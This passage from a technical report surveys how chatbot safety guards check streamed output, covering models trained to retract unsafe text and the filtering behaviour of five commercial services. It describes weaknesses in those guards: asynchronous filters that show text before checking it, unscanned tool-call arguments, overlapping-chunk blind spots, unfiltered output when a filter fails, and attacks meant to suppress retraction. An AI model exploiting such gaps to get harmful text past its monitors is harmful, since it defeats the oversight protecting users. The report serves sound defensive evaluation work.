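### Models that retract their own text

A model can also learn to retract its own unsafe text. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a special reset token after an unsafe beginning. The software then removes everything before the token from the response, but the model can still read the removed text, which may help it write a safer answer.

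Training with resets lowered the share of unsafe answers that Llama-3-8B gave to 1,033 harmful prompts to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% after similar training without resets. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the share fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. When Llama had only been trained to imitate examples of resets, it used the reset token on just 0.2% of the prompts. After a second stage of training, on pairs of better and worse responses, it used the token on 49.9%. The Llama model trained without resets gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of the prompts, so many of these resets probably deleted harmless text. Zhang and colleagues confirm that false alarms occurred.

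Restarting a long answer to fix one bad sentence is wasteful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) introduced BSAFE, which lets the model go back to any point and replace only the offending part. To do this, the model has to repeat the harmful passage before correcting it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) removed that step. The model names the type of violation, then issues a command to delete the last X tokens. The software keeps a small buffer and deletes the tokens before the user sees them. Unlike CARE, it does not roll back the KV cache, so the deleted passage stays in the model's context. Leaving the cache unchanged makes the method easier to run on a busy server.

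The team created training examples by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so they always knew the right place to cut. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on its own mistakes. A safe answer or a successful correction received a reward of 1. The penalty was 0.5 for an unnecessary deletion, 0.2 for a failed correction, and 1 for a violation that the model left in place.

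On harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, ordinary models gave harmful answers 24% to 28% of the time and the retrained ones 1% to 2%. Models that had only the first training stage, without practice on real mistakes, gave harmful answers 14% to 17% of the time. In a harder test, attackers inserted malicious material after a harmless beginning. These attacks succeeded 68% to 81% of the time against ordinary models and 3% to 7% against the retrained ones.

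Sel and colleagues then blocked the deletion command to see how much it contributed. With the command, 1% of answers were harmful, compared with 18% without it and 7% when it was blocked only in the middle of an answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from deleting text rather than from better first drafts. This is better evidence for rollback than CARE's main comparison, because only the model's ability to delete changes. The test may exaggerate the effect somewhat, since the model had learned to rely on the command.

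An attack that makes a model write harmful text could also stop it from retracting that text. To test this, the team tried an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, and then a version that also tried to suppress the deletion command. The second version succeeded no more often than the first, at 4.7% on one set of prompts and 4.3% on another. An external guard would still offer a more independent check and avoid the training, which took about 800 GPU hours for each model.

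### Delay in seconds

CARE reports delay in wait tokens, and the equivalent time in seconds depends on generation speed. At 60 tokens per second, introspection's 57 wait tokens take just under a second. Sel and colleagues report that their shorter command saves about 73 tokens per correction, or 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model. That implies a speed of 21 to 29 tokens per second, at which introspection's 57 tokens would take between two and three seconds.

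Wait tokens also exclude the time the guard takes. Hu and colleagues kept their 13-billion-parameter guard in ordinary memory or on disk, and moving it to the GPU for each check could easily take longer than generating 20 tokens. Three of the rewriting methods, contrastive decoding, reward-guided decoding and introspection, all have between 57 and 61 wait tokens, but they need very different amounts of computation, so their actual delays could differ widely.

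Other teams measured time directly. Zhang and colleagues found that resets delayed the first useful token by about a second and reduced the server's useful output by 12%. These figures come from harmful prompts, on which the model reset very often. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the delay with little loss of safety. Fonseca and colleagues report that SafeNudge increased the time per token by 32%, while a method that filtered candidate tokens at every step tripled it. TRACE's edits added 3%.

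Ending an unsafe answer early saves time. Yu and colleagues calculated that stopping unsafe responses at SentGuard's first alarm would save between 64 and 451 tokens per response, depending on the data set. A rollback loop with CARE's settings could instead generate up to 200 additional tokens for the same response.

### Effects on ordinary answers

These experiments provide little evidence about people who ask harmless questions, who make up most chatbot users. WildJailbreak's test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, and the Qwen team does not report separate results for the harmless prompts inside CARE.

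The other systems provide some indirect evidence. Fonseca and colleagues ran SafeNudge on 260 tasks from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Almost none of the original answers were unsafe, so some of the nudges must have been false alarms that led the model away from its task.

Zhang and colleagues' models almost never reset on ordinary tasks. Sel and colleagues found no loss on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For example, Gemma 2 9B scored 70.6% on a general knowledge test before the training and 70.7% after.

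Such tests can miss damage, though. BSAFE's developers had not reported any loss in mathematics. But Sel and colleagues trained a model on data generated with BSAFE's method and had a stronger model compare its answers with those of an ordinary model. The stronger model preferred the ordinary model's answers 71.8% of the time. When Sel and colleagues used their own training data instead, the result was almost even, at 50.6% to 49.4%.

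Researchers could make a similar comparison for the rollback loop by running it on everyday requests, counting how often it intervenes, and comparing each rewritten answer with the original. In a pilot study of contrastive decoding, Hu and colleagues scored the originally safe answers separately and found that the quality of those answers fell from 64.5 to almost zero as the steering became stronger. For the full loop, they report only the average over all answers.

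## What deployed services do

A developer who builds a chatbot on a commercial model can often get a guard from the company that provides the model. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on many of its Claude models, and Microsoft filters the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, offers Guardrails as part of Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies. Alibaba Cloud sells guards for its Model Studio platform. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that developers set up around a model of their choice.

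In documentation from April to November 2026, all five companies describe ways to stop an answer partway through. None describes a loop like CARE's, in which the same model deletes text it has not yet shown and writes a safer version. This finding covers only the public record, and a service that holds text back could delete and rewrite some of it without developers noticing.

### Checking text before or after the user sees it

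By default, Azure collects the model's output in a buffer, filters it, and then releases it to the user in chunks, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Developers can switch to an asynchronous filter, which runs while each token goes straight to the user. The filter's signal then arrives within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. That is roughly 250 tokens, or six times the length of CARE's buffer.

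Microsoft advises apps that use the asynchronous filter to remove flagged text from the screen, which may work for people who read steadily. Suppose the model generates 60 tokens per second and the user reads 6. If the harm starts at token 100 and the signal comes at token 350, about six seconds have passed and the user has read only 35 tokens, so the app can erase the harmful part before the user reaches it. If the answer is harmful from the first word and the signal comes after the same 250-token delay, the user has already read about 25 tokens of it. Erasing doesn't protect a user who skips ahead, or a program that acts on the text as it arrives.

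In Microsoft's sample data, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and Azure streams the song word by word. The app receives almost 1,000 characters before Azure sends a notice covering characters 65 to 1,056, counted from the start of the prompt, and ends the stream because the text matches protected material. Microsoft warns that text flagged this late may fall outside its Customer Copyright Commitment.

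Azure also reports how much of the text the filter has checked. In asynchronous mode, a developer could use this to display only the checked text, which would buffer the output again under the developer's own rules. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal tools and creative writing.

Bedrock has the same two modes. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode scans one or more chunks before sending them, while the asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones if a scan flags a problem. For Bedrock's agents, the default interval between checks is 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026).

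NeMo Guardrails does the opposite by default, showing the user each 200-token chunk before checking it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. Developers must change the `stream_first` setting to have chunks checked first. NVIDIA's example of a cautious configuration does this with 300-token chunks. At 60 tokens per second, the first chunk takes five seconds to fill, compared with two-thirds of a second for CARE's buffer.

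In NVIDIA's measurements, streaming with the default settings cut the average wait for the first token by 85% compared with not streaming. That figure doesn't measure how much delay checking the text before displaying it would add.

With the default settings, objectionable text may already have reached the user when the guard blocks it, as NVIDIA's developer blog post *Stream Smarter and Safer* says. The post also claims that checking by chunk keeps partial output from exposing unsafe content, which is not true with those settings.

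Overlapping the chunks helps only when the related parts of a harmful answer are close together. With 200 new tokens and 50 old ones, the guard reads at most 250 tokens at a time. If an answer lists ingredients at the beginning and gives the instructions 400 tokens later, the guard never reads both together. CARE's guard would read both, because it rereads the whole answer at every check. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need a lot of context.

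Alibaba Cloud describes two ways to divide the text. The software can send every N characters as a separate batch, or it can send the latest N characters each time X new ones arrive, so that neighbouring checks overlap. *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* says the guard checks each segment before the user sees it, but also tells developers to revoke harmful text already on the screen. Both instructions make sense if a later segment can change the verdict on an earlier one. For example, the first half of a recipe for an explosive might pass as chemistry homework until the guard checks the second half.

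### What the application receives after a flag

Azure returns an error if it flags the prompt. If it flags the answer during streaming, it ends the stream, and the last message gives "content_filter" as the reason, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. NeMo Guardrails ends the stream with a short error message to the application, naming the check that blocked the text. In both cases the developer decides whether the user then sees the unfinished answer, an apology, or an empty space where the text was. NVIDIA states that this is the caller's responsibility.

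If the guard flags the prompt, Bedrock sends the user a message that the developer wrote in advance and discards the model's work. If the guard flags the answer, Bedrock replaces it with a preset message, as described in AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

Bedrock can also mask personal information and let the rest of the answer through. For example, a sentence with a name and an email address becomes "My name is {NAME} and my email is {EMAIL}". Of the actions in these companies' documentation, this is the closest to editing a passage in place, but no model writes replacement text. Masking suits violations that consist of a single word or number. Masking the names of the chemicals in a set of dangerous instructions might leave most of the harm. Masking also doesn't work in the asynchronous mode, because the user already has the text.

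AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* describes some practical problems with masking. The service returns the same stop reason for masked and blocked answers, so the developer has to turn on a detailed trace to tell them apart, and that trace contains the unmasked names. The guard also doesn't scan the arguments that a model writes when it calls a tool, so harmful text in an email that a software agent sends through a tool would go unchecked.

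Alibaba's Model Studio returns an error when its output guard flags a complete answer. In Alibaba Cloud's example, the user asks for a plan to rob a bank and the error message concerns the output, so the question apparently passed the prompt check. A separate moderation service can supply a substitute answer, chosen at random from prepared replies for the kind of violation it found.

Model Studio's recommended guards are based on Qwen3Guard. Qwen describes Alibaba's cloud service as "powered by Qwen3Guard technology", but doesn't specify whether that means the streaming guard or the one for complete text. Model Studio's code examples all request complete answers, so it is unclear whether Alibaba runs Qwen3Guard-Stream in its own product. The experiment with CARE remains the only published account of that guard in a rollback loop.

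### Handing the answer to another Claude model

When one of Anthropic's classifiers fires during a stream, the text stops and the final message gives "refusal" as the reason, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer then has to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that the refusals will otherwise continue. In CARE, the software deletes 40 tokens from the model's context and continues, while with Anthropic's classifiers the developer has to do the cleanup, which affects at least a whole turn.

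Anthropic also offers a handover, which was still in beta in November 2026. When a classifier declines a request, another Claude model can take over within the same call. Developers can accept Anthropic's choice of model for each category or name up to three of their own. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two ways of treating the unfinished answer:

- In a stream, the text already sent stays where it is. A marker records the point where the first model stopped, and the second model continues from there.
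- Without streaming, the service drops the unfinished text, and the second model answers from the beginning without reading it.

This is the closest documented match to CARE's loop, except that a different model writes the new text and the service reports which one to the developer. In a stream, the second model also continues from whatever opening the first one wrote. The non-streaming version starts over instead, which it can do because the user hasn't read anything yet.

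The handover also differs in purpose from CARE, which tries to get safer text out of the same model. Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to what the model can do, so a less capable model may answer a request that a stronger model's classifiers block. For example, a question about a software vulnerability may be too risky for a model that could write a working attack but acceptable for one that couldn't. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning can also set off its classifiers, and the handover lets the user still get an answer in those cases.

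According to Anthropic, developers who retry a refused request with the same model usually get another refusal. This fits with the weak results for plain resampling in CARE, though the situations aren't quite the same, because a new draft of the answer can't help if the classifier flagged the prompt.

After a handover, later requests in the same conversation that allow fallbacks go straight to the second model for about an hour. This saves the developer from paying for a refusal on every turn, but one false alarm can move the rest of a long conversation to a weaker model. If the second model is overloaded, the handover fails and the user gets the original refusal, so a developer who expects many refusals needs spare capacity on both models.

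### When the guard fails

If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. In Microsoft's example, a non-streaming call returns the usual success code with a note that "The contents are not filtered". Developers have to check for that note to know that the content wasn't filtered.

NeMo Guardrails seems to fail closed in its non-streaming mode. According to NVIDIA, if a call to a model fails, the software by default returns the message "Internal server error." instead of an answer. Many of its guards are themselves models, so this should cover calls to them too. In *Text moderation for streaming output from a language model*, Alibaba Cloud tells developers to repeat the check after a timeout or a server error. Developers decide whether to hold the text in the meantime.

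The table summarises the five services. "Not found" means that no public statement turned up.

| Service | Prompt check | Unit of response check | Text held back or shown first | Action on a flagged answer | If the guard fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude API | Can refuse before any output | Not found | User may see part of the answer before a refusal | Stop; optionally, another Claude model continues | Not found |
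| Microsoft: Azure filters | Error if flagged | Chunks; up to about 1,000 characters in asynchronous mode | Held back by default; asynchronous mode shows it first | Stop | Answer goes out unfiltered |
| AWS: Bedrock Guardrails | Preset message if flagged | One or more chunks; 50 characters by default for agents | Held back by default; asynchronous mode shows it first | Preset message or masking; asynchronous mode blocks later chunks | Not found |
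| NVIDIA: NeMo Guardrails | Optional | 200 tokens plus 50 of earlier context by default | Shown first by default | Stop with an error | Error message without streaming; not found for streaming |
| Alibaba Cloud: guardrail services | Available | Number of characters that the developer sets | Held back, with advice to revoke text already shown | Stop, then erase the text or show a preset reply; Model Studio returns an error | Advice to repeat the check |

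### Costs and false alarms

Frequent checks can cost nearly as much as the model. In an example from Alibaba Cloud, a service makes ten calls per second to a Qwen model, each producing about 1,000 tokens. The model costs about 207,000 yuan a month. Checking every 500 tokens adds about 38,800 yuan, or 19%, and checking every 200 tokens adds 97,200 yuan, or 47%. Those checks use the cheaper of two moderation services. The one Alibaba built for language models costs twice as much per check, so using it every 200 tokens would add about 194,400 yuan.

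For more frequent checks, Alibaba recommends a fixed price of about 33,300 yuan a month for 1,000 checks per second, which it says is enough to check every three to five tokens. But ten 1,000-token calls per second come to 10,000 tokens, so 1,000 checks would allow only one every ten tokens. That is still far more frequent than checking every 200 tokens, and it costs about a third as much.

The service joins the fragments of an answer so that the guard can check them together. Alibaba gives the limit for the joined text as 5,000 characters in one place and 2,000 in another. A 600-token answer in English has about 2,400 characters, which would exceed only the lower limit.

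Vendors rarely publish false-positive rates, but Anthropic's billing rules give some indication of its own. It charges for a refusal before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these included biology and the development of competing AI models, but not cybersecurity or the general category for other harms. When a refusal comes partway through an answer, the developer pays for the input and the text already sent, in any category.

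Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers system uses one classifier to read the prompt and another to score the answer at each token, so it can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

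Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But that version refused far too many harmless requests. The figures for refusals and added computation come from a later version, which Anthropic tested mainly with automated attacks, so they don't describe the same system that withstood the 3,000 hours of attack.

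The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, evaluates the answer together with the prompt, which helps against attacks that make a harmful answer look harmless on its own. Small probes first check the activations of the chatbot's own model, averaging their scores over a short window of tokens, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. Anthropic reports that the system uses a fortieth of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on every exchange, and that it refuses 0.05% of production traffic, a figure that includes correct refusals.

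This is the best public evidence that a company can check answers during streaming at large scale without interrupting many users. We can learn little from it about rollback, because both systems block answers rather than repair them. The company also aimed them at a narrow set of very dangerous subjects, and a guard that had to cover harassment, medical advice and copyright as well would probably raise more false alarms.

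### Answers that disappear from the screen

In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's chatbot reported that answers about Chinese politics appeared on the screen and then were replaced by a message that the subject was beyond the chatbot's scope. This late check looks much like the procedure Alibaba recommends, in which the app removes the text and shows a preset reply.

Such a report proves that the text reached the user, but it is much weaker evidence of why the text was replaced. A classifier on the company's servers might have flagged the answer, but a list of forbidden words in the app could have the same effect. The replacement could be a fixed message or something the model wrote.

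A user also cannot reliably tell whether the model still has the erased words in its context. If the model can repeat them when asked, the app probably removed them only from the screen. If it refuses, the words may be gone, or the guard may have blocked the second request too.

Visible retractions are also an unreliable measure of how often services intervene, because they happen only when a service displays text before the guard has finished checking it. A service that holds text back can delete as much or more, and its users would notice at most a pause.
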